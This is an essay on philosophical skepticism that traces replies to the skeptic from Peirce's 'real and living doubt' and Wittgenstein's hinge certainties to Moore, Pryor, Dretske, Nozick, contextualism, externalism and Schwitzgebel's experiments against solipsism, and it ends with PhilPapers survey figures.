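In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Peirce replied to Descartes that "we cannot begin with complete doubt." He argued that people come to philosophy with the beliefs they already have, and that resolving to doubt these beliefs does not remove them, since it never occurs to anyone to question most of them. He predicted that Descartes's followers would not rest until they had formally recovered everything they had formally given up, which he compared to going to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. People do sometimes come to doubt what they once believed, but Peirce held that they do so because they have "a positive reason."

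In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce argued that a belief brings with it a habit of acting in a certain way when the occasion arises. Doubt, he thought, is an uneasy state, like the irritation of a nerve, and it sets off a struggle to reach a belief, which he called inquiry. Suppose you are sure that your train leaves at 9:10, but at nine o'clock you see people with suitcases running for the platform. You begin to doubt, and you check the departures board, which ends the inquiry. If you had merely written "Does my train leave at 9:10?" on a sheet of paper as a philosophical exercise, you would not have checked the board. Peirce held that turning a statement into a question is not enough to start an inquiry, and that without "a real and living doubt" all discussion is idle.

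Gaṅgeśa had used regular behavior as evidence that a doubt was absent. Peirce argued that a proof needs only premises free of actual doubt, whereas Descartes wanted premises that nobody could possibly doubt. If nobody doubts the premises, Peirce wrote, they "cannot be more satisfactory than they are". For example, if reading the departures board has ended your doubt, you don't need a proof that the board is working.

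This account confuses what causes a doubt with what justifies it. Stella's fear that she has HIV makes her deeply uneasy and drives her to investigate, so it fits Peirce's description of a real doubt, even though she has no good reason for it. An inquiry can also be worthwhile when no doubt started it. An auditor may check a company's accounts without any unease, because the law requires it, and find a serious error.

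Peirce's demand for a positive reason to doubt is what counts against the skeptic. Descartes thought he had such reasons, because his senses had sometimes deceived him and his dreams had seemed real. These are good reasons to look twice at a distant tower, but they are reasons to doubt the fire in front of you only if the mere possibility of error is a reason for doubt. Descartes said that for his purposes it was. Peirce assumed it was not, and Wittgenstein tried to explain why not.

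### Wittgenstein on what a doubt takes for granted

Wittgenstein wrote the notes in *On Certainty* (1969) during the last eighteen months of his life, and made the last entry two days before he died in April 1951. He was responding to G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher who had listed things he claimed to know for certain, such as that here was one hand and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein never revised the notes, and philosophers still disagree about what they mean. In a new edition and translation, *Über Gewißheit / On Certainty* (2025), Peter Hacker restored remarks about knowing other people's minds that the first editors had left out. He also translated *Gründe* as "reasons" instead of "grounds", to keep the connection with reasoning.

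Wittgenstein agreed with Moore that these things are certain, but thought Moore was wrong to say that he *knew* them. If someone says she doesn't know whether there is a hand here, we can tell her to look closer, and this possibility of checking is essential to how we talk about knowing. Moore was already looking at his hand and had nothing left to check. Wittgenstein also asked whether he could doubt that he had a brain. He could imagine surgeons opening his skull and finding it empty, but imagining this gave him no grounds for doubt, because everything supported his having a brain and nothing counted against it.

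Wittgenstein's more original claim, in remark 115, is that a person who tried to doubt everything would not manage to doubt anything: "The game of doubting itself presupposes certainty." In remark 450, he adds that a doubt about everything would not be a doubt.

Suppose you suspect that your kitchen scale reads too high. You put a 500-gram brass weight on it, the display shows 520, and you conclude that the scale adds 20 grams. That conclusion depends on the weight being accurate. You could check the weight on a jeweler's balance, but then you would be relying on the balance. Now suppose you doubt the scale, the weight and the balance all at once, along with your eyesight, your memory of what the display showed, and your understanding of the numerals. You could then learn nothing about the scale from the reading of 520 or from any other reading. You could still say, "The scale may be wrong,"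 but nothing would count as finding out, and you would have no more reason to suspect the scale than to trust it.

In remarks 341 to 343, Wittgenstein compares the things we leave unquestioned to hinges, on which our questions and doubts turn as a door does: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He denies that we leave these things unquestioned only because we can't investigate everything and have to make do with assumptions. In *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, Wright (2004) takes these remarks to express the overarching idea of the notes.

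The example of the scale supports less than Wittgenstein seems to want. It shows that every test relies on some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all tests rely on the same one, just as it doesn't follow from everyone's having a mother that one person is everyone's mother. You can trust the weight on Monday to test the scale, and trust the scale on Tuesday to test the weight. So the argument rules out doubting everything at once, but a skeptic might still doubt each thing in turn.

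Crispin Wright's classification of Wittgenstein's examples helps to answer her. Some fixed points, like the accuracy of the brass weight, belong to a single occasion, and we can test them on another. We keep others from one situation to the next. Wright says that if he doubted his own name, he would cast doubt on a huge amount of what he takes for granted about himself, as well as the methods by which he learned it. The most important fixed points for skepticism are what he calls "Proper Hinges", such as that the earth has existed for many years. A historian can check a story about Napoleon against letters and diaries, but these are evidence about Napoleon only if there was a past for them to come from. If the world had begun five minutes ago, complete with faded letters, everything would look the same. Wright therefore thinks that no evidence, on any occasion, counts for or against a long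 past, although we assume one whenever we investigate history.

### Three accounts of hinge commitments

Wright's Proper Hinges are exactly the things for which the skeptic says we have no evidence. Most philosophers who write about hinge commitments, the things that must stand fast for any questioning to take place, agree with the skeptic that we lack this evidence but disagree about whether the lack matters.

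Wright thinks we are entitled to trust some things without evidence. He imagines counting the books on a shelf and getting 26. The count is reliable only if his senses and memory are working and no books are popping in and out of existence, and he has checked none of this. Nobody can reasonably demand that he check first, because the check would have presuppositions of its own and he would never get around to counting the books. By Wright's definition, you are entitled to a presupposition of an inquiry if there is no evidence against it, and if accepting a duty to justify it would commit you to justifying the presuppositions of that justification, and so on without end. He compares this to riding a bicycle, where you take a risk on the steering and the road surface.

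This argument does not cover Proper Hinges, because we have no idea how to begin justifying them. Wright suggests we may trust them for a related reason. Someone who gave them all up could no longer think of herself as living in a world that extends beyond what she is directly aware of. She would have no past to learn from and no laws of nature to rely on, so she could not work out what to do.

Annalisa Coliva, whose view Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard discuss in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (2024), thinks hinges don't need this kind of entitlement because accepting them is part of being rational. The rule that bishops move diagonally is part of chess even though it is not a move in the game. Likewise, people who weigh the evidence of their senses already accept that there is an external world, rather than discovering it from that evidence. Coliva therefore thinks the skeptic is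 too quick to infer, from our lack of evidence for hinges, that accepting them is not rational. She counts only very general presuppositions as hinges, so "I have two hands" is not one.

Duncan Pritchard argues that both Wright and Coliva misdescribe our attitude to hinge commitments. You can trust a babysitter while wondering a little whether you should, but you don't wonder whether you have hands while you wash them. He thinks hinge commitments are a kind of animal certainty that we show in what we do. In his view they are not beliefs in the sense that matters for knowledge, because we do not hold them for reasons and cannot assess them rationally. Underlying them all is a certainty that our picture of the world is broadly right, which shows in our certainty about ordinary things such as our names, our hands and the language we speak. We could not assess the whole picture, because we would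 have to rely on it to do so. Pritchard thinks this is no more a limitation than our inability to imagine a square circle.

These differences affect what each of them can say about the cup and the vat. Suppose you know that there is a cup in front of you, and you notice that if there is, you are not a brain in a vat with no cup nearby. Wright's view implies that your entitlement lets you know you are not such a brain, although your evidence for the cup does not become evidence against the vat. Coliva holds that we do not know our hinges, and she gives up the closure principle. Pritchard also thinks you don't know you are not in a vat, but he keeps closure because his version covers only beliefs formed by deduction. If your certainty that you are not in a vat is neither a belief nor something you deduced, the principle does not apply to it.

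Pritchard's solution is ingenious, but it has an odd consequence. A student who first hears about the brain-in-a-vat scenario, thinks about it overnight, and decides that she is not in a vat seems to have formed a belief, but Pritchard has to deny that she has. Coliva has to say that you could know there is a cup on the table without knowing that you are not a brain in a vat somewhere with no cup. Against Wright, Pritchard objects that it is hard to understand how anyone could know something with no rational basis for thinking it true.

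### Does a hinge have to be true?

In 1968 Barry Stroud objected to a family of arguments against skepticism, including some by Peter Strawson. These arguments start from something the skeptic must grant, such as that we think and speak, and conclude that certain other things must be true for this to be possible. Stroud replied that it might be enough for us to *believe* those other things, even if they were false. To rule that out, Strawson would need another premise, such as that a statement has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true, and a skeptic has no reason to accept that premise.

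The same objection applies to Wittgenstein's argument. You had to trust the brass weight to test the scale, but the weight might be a bad copy that really weighs 520 grams, in which case the scale was right. A brain in a vat would need fixed points too. It could have the experience of reading *On Certainty*, agree that doubting presupposes certainty, and treat "I have two hands" as a hinge, even though it has no hands.

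Pritchard's co-author Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, who wrote the other half of the book, would deny that hinges can be false. On her reading of Wittgenstein, hinges are rules, and rules are neither true nor false. In her view, someone who says that there are other people is expressing a condition for making sense, not stating a fact. If she is right, Stroud's question does not arise.

Wright considers a similar reply and rejects it. Players can give a game whatever rules they like, but inquiry aims to find out what is true, and a badly chosen rule could defeat that aim. He adds that "The earth has existed for many years past" looks like an ordinary statement about the earth, even if it also guides how we treat evidence. Wright's objection seems right to many readers because making the earth's age a rule of inquiry would not change how old the earth is. He admits, though, that a defender of the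 later Wittgenstein would dispute his assumption that truth is independent of our practices.

Wright concedes Stroud's point, writing that being entitled to accept something "has no direct connection with the likelihood of its truth". His argument is about what it is reasonable to do, given that we have to trust something or abandon inquiry. A skeptic who says that we have no evidence for our most basic commitments can therefore agree with him. She has to give up only the further claim that it is unreasonable to keep relying on them.

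By 1985 Strawson had stopped trying to refute the skeptic and held, like Hume, that we cannot help believing in an external world. Pritchard objects that this does not resolve skepticism as a paradox, because the claims about the cup and the vat conflict whether or not anyone can accept the skeptical conclusion. He would rather show that the paradox depends on the mistaken idea that we could assess all our commitments at once. But even if we cannot, our picture of the world might still be wrong, as the brain's is.

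### Could anyone call a dogma a hinge?

If some commitments need no evidence, people may be tempted to count their favorite opinions among them. A member of a sect could say that the founder's prophecies never fail, and that since this is a hinge for him, nobody may ask him for reasons. Wright worries that his own account might be too permissive in this way and allow belief in God along with belief in the external world, but he leaves the question for another occasion.

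His conditions exclude the prophecies if any of them have failed, because then there is evidence against the claim. A vaguer dogma, such as the belief that an undetectable spirit guides all events, is harder to exclude because no evidence could count against it. But people can count books, weigh flour and study Napoleon without believing in the spirit, so giving up that belief would not end inquiry. Coliva's account excludes it for much the same reason.

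Pritchard can reply that declaring something a hinge does not make it one, because we do not choose what we are certain of. This reply works against an adult convert who has read some philosophy, but less well against someone who grew up in the sect. Wittgenstein observed that "the child learns by believing the adult", and a child can absorb the prophecies in the same way as the names of colors. Losing faith in them might later throw her whole view of the world into confusion, which is how Pritchard recognizes a hinge. His account describes what stands fast for a person, which can include beliefs that should not.

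Peirce's standard of actual doubt has the same weakness. In *The Fixation of Belief*, he recalls a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Someone who avoids every cause of doubt will have premises free of actual doubt, but they may be terrible. Peirce called this the method of tenacity and expected it to fail, because people notice that others disagree with them and may have equally good opinions. But a sect can prevent this by keeping its members away from outsiders. Peirce gave a better answer in his earlier essay, where he wrote that if "disciplined and candid minds" examine a theory and refuse to accept it, its author *ought* to have doubts.

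So the absence of doubt should count for much less when someone has arranged it. Ordinary hinges do resist some evidence. If you can't feel your hand on a freezing night, you conclude that it is numb, not gone. But if you woke up in a hospital after an explosion, you would check that it was still there. Hinges can also change for everyone, and Wittgenstein compared them to a riverbed, which shifts more slowly than the water. One of his usual examples of a certainty was that he had never been on the moon. In 1950 anyone could have said the same. By the end of 1969, when his editors published the notes, four men had walked there. The sect member is different because he will not say what would make him reconsider.

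### Does universal skepticism refute itself?

Wittgenstein's complaint is that a universal doubter fails to doubt. An older complaint is that she contradicts herself. The critic needs the premise that commitment to a claim brings commitment to belief in it being justified, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the Commitment Iteration Principle. The derivation then goes as follows:

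1. The universal skeptic is committed to the claim that suspension of judgment is the only justified attitude to whether there is a cup on the table. (Call this the cup verdict.)
2. By the Commitment Iteration Principle, she is also committed to belief in the cup verdict being justified.
3. Her skepticism applies to every claim, including the cup verdict, so she is committed to suspension of judgment being the only justified attitude to it.
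4. Her commitments in steps 2 and 3 are inconsistent.

The Pyrrhonian suspends judgment about the principle, but others also have reasons to question it. A woman whose son has been missing at sea for a year might believe that he is alive and admit that nothing she knows justifies her belief. She is committed to his being alive, but not to her belief being justified. Other people may think she should reconsider, but she has not contradicted herself.

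The principle is more plausible for someone who presents a claim as the conclusion of a good argument. If you tell people that the regress of reasons proves that no belief is justified, you seem to be telling them that they would be justified in believing it. The charge of self-refutation therefore works best against a skeptic who tries to prove her position. She can avoid it by borrowing her premises from us, pointing out that we ourselves accept closure, think we know about the cup, and cannot say how we know that we are not in a vat. Even if accepting the skeptical conclusion were self-refuting, we would learn only that we must give up at least one of these claims, and we would still have to find out which.

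### Inquiry without a clean start

Fallibilism, the view that knowledge and justified belief do not require certainty, is now almost universal among philosophers who study knowledge. They often complain that the skeptic sets the standard too high. Hannon, in *Skepticism, Fallibilism, and Rational Evaluation*, quotes Hans-Johann Glock's comparison with someone who says that London has no physicians because he takes "physician" to mean a person who can cure any disease within twenty minutes. Hannon replies that a good skeptic argues that our beliefs fall short by ordinary standards, and that a fallibilist could agree.

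Fallibilism is more useful as advice about how to inquire. A fallibilist can admit that any of her beliefs might be wrong and still keep them, because saying that a belief might be wrong is different from saying there is reason to think it is. Any station's departures board might be wrong, but there is reason to think so if it still shows yesterday's trains.

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and sociologist, compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it. Even Descartes, who wanted to discard all his beliefs and start again, relied on his old judgments of probability while he rebuilt, so he never gave up everything at once. Neurath's comparison still allows a patient skeptic to question every belief eventually,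 since the sailors might in time replace every plank. It also doesn't prove that the beliefs are sound, since a crew could go on repairing a ship that was slowly sinking.

The default-and-challenge model, which Michael Williams and others have defended, adds a rule about when to revise a belief. You may rely on a belief without proof until someone gives you a reason to think that it is false or that you formed it in an unreliable way. Then you have to answer the challenge or give up the belief. The Nyāya philosophers had a similar rule. Wright's account of warrant also fits, since he holds that the result of an inquiry is no stronger than your warrant for the presuppositions you have a specific reason to question. For example, if you believe the pharmacy closes at six, you have to answer someone who says it changed its hours last week, but not someone who asks "How do you know?" with no particular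 reason for doubt in mind.

Challenges that follow this rule can be very broad. Hannon describes Irena, who reads many studies and concludes that the death penalty does not reduce the murder rate. She thinks the studies persuaded her, but if she already opposed the death penalty on moral grounds, she probably judged the studies on the other side more harshly without noticing. Hannon cites much psychological research on this tendency and argues that many beliefs people reach by reasoning do not amount to knowledge. Peirce could approve of this doubt because it has a positive reason behind it. It also has fixed points, since Hannon has to trust the psychologists' experiments and his own ability to reason from them. He could not extend the doubt to all reasoning without losing his grounds for it.

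The default-and-challenge model deals better with the regress of reasons than with the argument about the vat. The regress continues only if someone keeps asking for reasons without giving any, and the model allows you to stop answering. A skeptic can object that this rule only settles whose turn it is to speak, and that a belief gains no support from going unchallenged. But this assumes that a belief needs support before anyone challenges it, and she has to argue for that. In the vat case, she has already given an argument, as the model requires of a challenger, so she is entitled to a reply.

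## Do we know that the skeptical scenarios are false?

The argument about the cup also applies to your hands. The closure premise becomes that if you are justified in believing you have hands, you are justified in believing you are not a handless brain in a vat. The vat premise is that you lack justification for believing you are not such a brain. Philosophers often put the argument in terms of knowledge rather than justification, and most replies apply to both versions.

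Hinge theorists hold that a commitment as basic as the one that we are not in a vat needs no evidence. Other philosophers have tried to show that one of the skeptic's premises is false, or that the truth of the vat premise depends on who is talking.

### Moore's hands

In *Proof of an External World* (1939), G. E. Moore offered what he considered a perfectly rigorous proof that there are things outside our minds. He held up his hands, gestured with the right and said, "Here is one hand," then gestured with the left and added, "and here is another." He concluded that two human hands existed at that moment, and therefore at least two external things.

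Moore thought that the premise of a proof must differ from its conclusion, that the person giving the proof must know the premise, and that the conclusion must follow from it. He insisted that his proof met these conditions. For comparison, he imagined two people who disagree about whether a page has three misprints. One of them can settle the question by pointing to each misprint.

But pointing works in that case because both people already accept that there is a page in front of them, whereas the skeptic does not accept that there are hands in front of Moore. Moore admitted that he could not prove his premise, since he would first have to prove that he was not dreaming. He said he had conclusive evidence that he was awake but could not list all of it. He thought he did not need a proof, because people can know things they cannot prove.

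Someone who agrees with Moore can turn the skeptic's argument around. She is justified in believing that she has hands, so by the closure premise she is also justified in believing that she is not a handless brain in a vat, and the vat premise is false. Her argument is as valid as the skeptic's, so to choose between them she has to ask whether she is surer that she has hands or that the vat premise is true. Moore was surer that he had hands than of anything a skeptic could use to argue otherwise. This is a sensible way to choose between claims that cannot all be true, and it lets her keep trusting her senses, but it does not explain what is wrong with the vat premise.

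### Pryor on what experience can justify

In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) tried to supply what Moore had left out. He aimed to satisfy non-skeptics that perception can justify our beliefs, without denying obvious facts about perception. This was a more modest aim than refuting the skeptic using only premises she would accept, which he did not expect to do.

Pryor noticed that the vat premise is less obvious when it concerns justification instead of knowledge. Even if you cannot *know* that you are not in a vat, it might be reasonable to assume so when you have no evidence to the contrary. He therefore constructed a better argument for the skeptic. He used a demon, but it works the same way with a vat:

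1. Any justification you have for believing that you are not in a vat rests partly on perception.
2. Perception can justify your beliefs only if you already have some justification, independent of perception, for believing that you are not in a vat.
3. So perception does not justify any of your beliefs about the world.

Suppose you pinch yourself to check that you are awake. You might have dreamed the pinch, so you would need another test to check that one, and so on. This regress rules out perceptual knowledge only if you must establish that you are awake before you can learn anything by perception.

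Pryor grants step 1 for the sake of argument and rejects step 2. On his view, which he calls dogmatism, seeming to see your hands is enough to justify you in believing that you have hands. You don't need evidence that your eyes are reliable, or any beliefs about your experience. He contrasts this with learning from your car's fuel gauge that you are out of gas, where your justification depends on your justification for believing that the gauge reads empty. Ordinary evidence, such as a doctor's warning that your medication causes hallucinations, can take away the justification that experience gives you, but Pryor doesn't count a philosopher's description of a vat as such evidence.

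Once your experience justifies your belief that you have hands, you can infer that you are not a handless brain. This inference looks too easy, because the Bayesian point about the cup also applies to hands. The vat hypothesis predicts that you will seem to see hands, so seeming to see them should not count against it.

One way out is to find a justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis that does not come from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Stewart Cohen, who starts from the rule that if you seem to see something red, you may conclude that something red is there, unless there is evidence against it. You can also apply such a rule to a supposition. If you suppose that you seem to see hands, you can conclude under that supposition that you have hands. You can then drop the supposition and conclude that *if* you seem to see hands, you have them.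 You have reached this conclusion without looking at anything, and it rules out your being a handless brain that seems to see hands. Cohen's proposal fits the Bayesian point, but it gives up step 1, which Pryor had conceded, and the skeptic will ask why the rule is a good one.

Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, asks a similar question about dogmatism. Why should having a certain feeling suggest that a belief is true? He thinks perception justifies our beliefs partly because we have justified background beliefs that such experiences are a good sign of the truth. Pryor's distinction between being justified and being able to show it provides an answer. Pryor quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a little child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it. A toddler who sees a ball is surely justified in believing it is there, even though she has no opinion about whether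 eyesight is reliable. This is a good reason not to require such opinions of everyone, but it does not explain why experience can justify beliefs.

A dogmatist may rely on her senses until she has an ordinary reason not to. But Pryor doubts that experience alone justifies a belief as specific as "that car is a Honda Accord."

### Zebras and disguised mules

Fred Dretske accepted the vat premise and rejected closure. In a 1970 example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you take your son to the zoo and tell him that the animals in a pen marked "Zebras" are zebras. You seem to know this, but your evidence is how the animals look and what the sign says, and both would be the same if the animals were cleverly disguised mules. Dretske concluded that you know they are zebras without knowing that they are not disguised mules, even though the first entails the second. Similarly, in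 his view, you can know from what you see and feel that you have hands without knowing that you are not a brain in a vat.

A defender of closure can reply that the principle does not require the *same* evidence for both claims. You might have other grounds for thinking that nobody has painted the mules, since the zoo would gain little from doing so and a keeper would probably tell someone. Those grounds would justify you in believing both claims, so the zoo example does not refute closure. But it is harder to find other grounds for thinking that you are not a brain in a vat, because what you know about computers and brains also comes from experiences that the vat could have produced.

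Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge (1981) supports Dretske in a different way. According to Nozick, you know something if:

1. it is true;
2. you believe it;
3. if it were true, you would believe it;
4. if it were false, you would not believe it.

The fourth condition is called sensitivity. To apply it, you imagine the situation most like the actual one in which your belief is false. If you had no hands, you would probably have lost them in an accident, and you would have noticed. Your belief that you have hands is therefore sensitive. But if you were a brain in a vat, you would still believe that you were not one. So on Nozick's theory you know that you have hands but don't know that you are not a brain in a vat, and closure fails.

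Sensitivity, which is closely related to Pinillos's hidden rule, may explain why the vat premise is so attractive. But a skeptic cannot safely use sensitivity to support that premise because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if knowledge requires sensitivity, closure fails and she loses her other premise.

The sensitivity condition also seems too strict. Nozick considered a grandmother who has excellent evidence that her grandson is not a thief, but who would believe in his innocence out of love even if he were guilty. He dealt with this case by requiring that she use the same method in both situations. This requirement does not help with Jonathan Vogel's example, in which you leave a glass of ice-cold lemonade in the hot sun, talk on the phone for half an hour, and conclude that the lemonade is no longer ice-cold. You surely know this. But if some freak event had kept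 it cold, you would have reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning, so your belief is not sensitive.

If Dretske and Nozick are right, you can keep your everyday knowledge while admitting that you cannot rule out being a brain in a vat. But then you can no longer rely on deduction to extend what you know, even in simple cases. You would have to say, "I know that I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain."

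Such caution sometimes seems right. A zoo inspector investigating fraud should rub the stripes with a damp cloth instead of reasoning that the animals are zebras and so cannot be mules. But a defender of closure can also explain this. The inspector has a reason to suspect a disguise, and until she has addressed that reason, she is not justified in believing that the animals are zebras either.

### Contextualism and the meaning of "know"

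Contextualists want to explain why the skeptic can seem right in a philosophy class and wrong everywhere else. David Lewis and Keith DeRose defended well-known versions of the view. Contextualists compare words like "know" to words like "tall". A ten-year-old who is tall for her class is not tall for a professional basketball player, so someone who calls her tall in one conversation and someone who calls her short in another may both be right.

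The encyclopedia article *Skepticism, Contemporary* illustrates this with a man named John, who thinks a bank is open this Saturday because he went there on a Saturday a month ago. If you have a check that you could deposit any time next week, you can truly say that John knows the bank is open. But if your business will go bankrupt unless you deposit the check on Saturday, it may be false to say that he knows. His evidence is the same in both cases, but people demand more of it when the stakes are higher.

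So when you buy gloves, "I know that I have hands" is true, and the vat premise is false. When you discuss the vat with a philosopher, the standards rise, and both the vat premise and the skeptic's conclusion become true. The closure premise is true in both conversations, as long as the standards stay the same within each one.

Hilary Kornblith objected in 2000 that contextualism answers the wrong skeptic. *Pragmatic Skepticism* (Rinard 2018) explains Kornblith's distinction between a skeptic who says that our evidence for having hands falls short of a high standard and one who says that we have no more evidence for having hands than for being a handless brain in a vat. Contextualism deals only with the first. Suppose that "know" requires 99 percent support in philosophy and 80 percent in a shop. If the evidence supports your having hands to 90 percent, you count as knowing it in the shop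 but not in philosophy. But if being a handless brain has equal support, neither possibility can have more than 50 percent, because they are incompatible. You would then not know that you have hands even in the shop.

Contextualists can answer that their theory is about what "know" means and was never meant to show how much evidence we have. They could combine it with a reply that does show this, such as Pryor's. But then that reply provides most of the answer to Kornblith's skeptic, and contextualism explains only why the milder skeptic is persuasive.

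Critics also object that if contextualism is true, people misunderstand the word "know". A student who worries that the skeptic has refuted her earlier claim to know something would be missing a change in the standards for "know". Nobody makes that mistake with "I" or "now". Contextualists might do better to compare "know" to "flat". Someone persuaded that no road is really flat, because every road has bumps, may feel that she was wrong to call one flat that morning.

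Contextualism is also hard to state. *Skepticism, Contemporary* points out that a contextualist discussing skepticism cannot truthfully say that Michael Jordan knows he has hands, or even justifiably say that people who attribute this knowledge to him in other contexts are right.

A contextualist can comfortably claim to know things in daily life, such as that she has hands. If someone turns the conversation to whether she is a brain in a vat, the same claim can become temporarily false. But her evidence and her hands have not changed, and she has as much reason as before to put on her gloves.

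### Externalism about justification

Kornblith's skeptic compares your evidence with that of a brain in a vat and finds them equal. Externalists deny that this settles whether you are justified, because they think justification can depend on facts you are unaware of, such as how reliably your belief was produced. On their view, if your experiences come from eyes and nerves that are reliable about hands, you are justified in believing that you have hands, even if the brain has the same experiences and you can't prove that your eyes are reliable. Externalists who keep closure reject the vat premise. They say the skeptic would have to show that something is actually wrong with how you came to believe that you are not in a vat, not just describe a possible deception.

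Ernest Sosa's version replaces sensitivity with a condition he called safety. A belief is safe if you could not easily have held it on the same basis and been wrong. If the world is roughly as we think it is, you could not easily have been a brain in a vat, so your belief that you are not one is safe, although it is not sensitive. Sosa thought people accept the vat premise because they confuse the two conditions.

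Safety also has counterexamples. In one by Juan Comesaña, Andy is giving a Halloween party and has hired Judy to direct guests down the left road to his house. He does not want Michael to find the party, so if Michael turns up, Judy will give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. You almost come disguised as Michael but change your mind, and Judy tells you to go left. You seem to know where the party is, but you could easily have been wrong. The example is a stronger objection to requiring safety for knowledge than to the general externalist idea.

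Externalism troubles many people because its reassurance is conditional. They are justified if their senses are reliable, and may not be if they are in a vat, but they want to know which situation they are in. An externalist can reply that you can know something without knowing that you know it, and that reliable senses can also give you knowledge of their own reliability, as when you have your eyes tested. The skeptic will object that this relies on perception to show that perception is reliable, and the externalist will agree but see no harm in it.

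The reply is less useful to someone who has stopped believing in the external world. Eric Schwitzgebel and Alan Moore, in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* (2015), note that Sosa's answer assumes a person who holds that belief. Someone who has suspended judgment has no such belief that could be safe, and the theory gives her no reason to form one. For everyone else, externalism permits ordinary confidence and suggests checking how often a particular source, such as a thermometer or a witness, is right.

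### Is a real world the best explanation?

One possible reason to believe in the external world is how well it explains our experience. Vogel, who came up with the lemonade example, argued in 1990 that skeptics must either leave our experiences unexplained or explain them in a contrived way. In a passage that Schwitzgebel and Moore quote, he wrote that "the fact that something is spherical explains why it behaves like a sphere", whereas something that behaves like a sphere without being one needs a longer explanation.

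Suppose you look at your hand and see five fingers, press it against a cold window and feel five fingertips, and then find five prints on the glass. A hand with five fingers explains all of this. If you are in a vat, nothing there has the shape of a hand, so the explanation must describe a computer that tracks an imaginary hand and produces the right sights and feelings at the right moments. The real hand seems the better explanation. If it is, the vat premise is false, even though both hypotheses predict the same experiences.

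Explanationism fits the Bayesian version of the problem better than Pryor's view does. An explanationist can say that you were entitled to favor the real-world explanation before any evidence came in, because simpler explanations deserve more confidence.

The explanationist then has to say what makes the vat hypothesis less simple, and why that makes it less likely to be true. Bertrand Russell argued in 1912 that the commonsense world is a simpler hypothesis than that life is a dream. Schwitzgebel and Moore find this odd, since the commonsense world contains billions of people and far more objects, while a dream contains only experiences. The explanationist can answer that we should count unexplained coincidences instead of objects.

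Someone who rejects the vat hypothesis because the ordinary view is simpler must also show that simplicity is a sign of truth, which is harder. She cannot point to the success of simple theories in science, because the vat hypothesis predicts our experience of that success too. But she can say that many theories fit any set of data, and that we could not choose between them on any subject without giving weight to simplicity. That is a reason for relying on simplicity, though it does not prove that the world is simple. A person who accepts this reply can believe that she has hands in the way she believes a well-supported scientific theory, and remain open to a better one.

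### Three experiments on the external world

If the external world is a hypothesis, someone might test it. The philosopher Schwitzgebel and his graduate student Moore (not G. E. Moore) tried to do this. Their target was radical solipsism, the view that nothing exists except one's own stream of conscious experience, not even an unconscious part of one's mind. Russell had argued that a solipsist cannot explain why a cat seems hungry after an absence. Schwitzgebel thought this argument was too hasty, because hungry cats can also appear in dreams.

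He did all the experiments in one day, with himself as the only subject. He allowed himself to trust his reasoning, his awareness of his own experiences, and his memory of what had happened since the experiments began. He did not assume that he or anything else had existed the day before. He realized that merely failing to control his experience would prove nothing. He willed himself to draw the queen of clubs from a deck and got the ten of diamonds, but a solipsist can accept that experiences come and go on their own.

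For the first experiment, he used what seemed to be a spreadsheet that could recognize prime numbers. It produced 20 four-digit numbers, leaving out those divisible by 2, 3 or 5. He spent about two seconds guessing whether each one was prime, let the spreadsheet answer, and then worked out the correct answers by hand. He reasoned that if nothing existed outside his consciousness, the instant answers on the screen should be no better than his guesses. His guesses matched the hand calculation for 11 numbers, and the spreadsheet's answers matched it for 19. The one mismatch was due to his own mistake in long division. When he repeated the test with Roman numerals, he got 13 right and the spreadsheet again got 19, with the mismatch again due to his mistake.

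The second experiment tested whether anything could preserve information that Schwitzgebel had forgotten. Alan Moore, or someone who seemed to be him, read out a list of 20 three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel could recall only seven. Moore then showed him what he said was the same list and told him that the numbers were the digits of 1 divided by 2012, without the zeros at the start. Schwitzgebel confirmed this by hand. The seven numbers he remembered were also on this list, and he estimated the odds of a chance match at about one in a million, even if there were a billion simple rules for making lists. He concluded that both lists came from the same rule, so the second included the 13 numbers he had forgotten. In a similar test with groups of three letters from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, he recalled eight of 20.

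Finally, they played 20 games of speed chess, with about five seconds per move. Schwitzgebel tried hard to win but lost 17, with one stalemate. He found it difficult to believe that nothing in the universe was better at chess than he was.

A solipsist could still say that these were just patterns in experience. When you seem to turn your eyes to the left, the scene shifts to the right, and she can treat this as a basic law relating one experience to another. Another basic law might make the word "prime" appear beside numerals that stand for prime numbers. Schwitzgebel admits that this is possible, but the numerals for primes have no particular look in common, and the law would have to work for Roman numerals as well. To explain the forgotten list, she would need a law that connects sounds with later sights across a gap, or a cause that works backward in time. She might also say that Schwitzgebel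 dreamed the chess games. He replies that dreams are usually vague about the moves, whereas these moves exploited real weaknesses in his play, which he recognized only afterward. If an unconscious part of his mind had chosen them, something existed outside his consciousness, and radical solipsism would still be false.

These answers make solipsism look contrived, which is how scientists usually reject a hypothesis. They do not help someone who doubts induction or recent memory, because the experiments rely on both. Moore, who won the chess games, jokes in a footnote that he may not have the same reason to believe that Schwitzgebel exists. A solipsist reading about the games can't rely on Schwitzgebel's result either. She would have to find something that beats her at chess, because his losses are only words in her experience.

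The experiments also don't refute the vat premise, because a computer that can simulate a whole world could easily recognize primes, store a list and win at chess. Schwitzgebel and Moore accept this, and say that the external world they found evidence for could be material or divine, or even an evil demon. Their evidence suggests that something exists outside your mind, but it doesn't suggest that you have hands.

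### What philosophers believe

Two surveys have recorded what professional philosophers think about the external world. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 931 of the 1,974 philosophers they invited from 99 leading departments took part in 2009. In 2020, they invited a broader group of 7,685, and 1,785 completed the survey. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned toward each view.

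| View of the external world | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-skeptical realism | 81.6% | 79.5% |
| Skepticism | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Idealism | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| Other | 9.2% | 9.8% |

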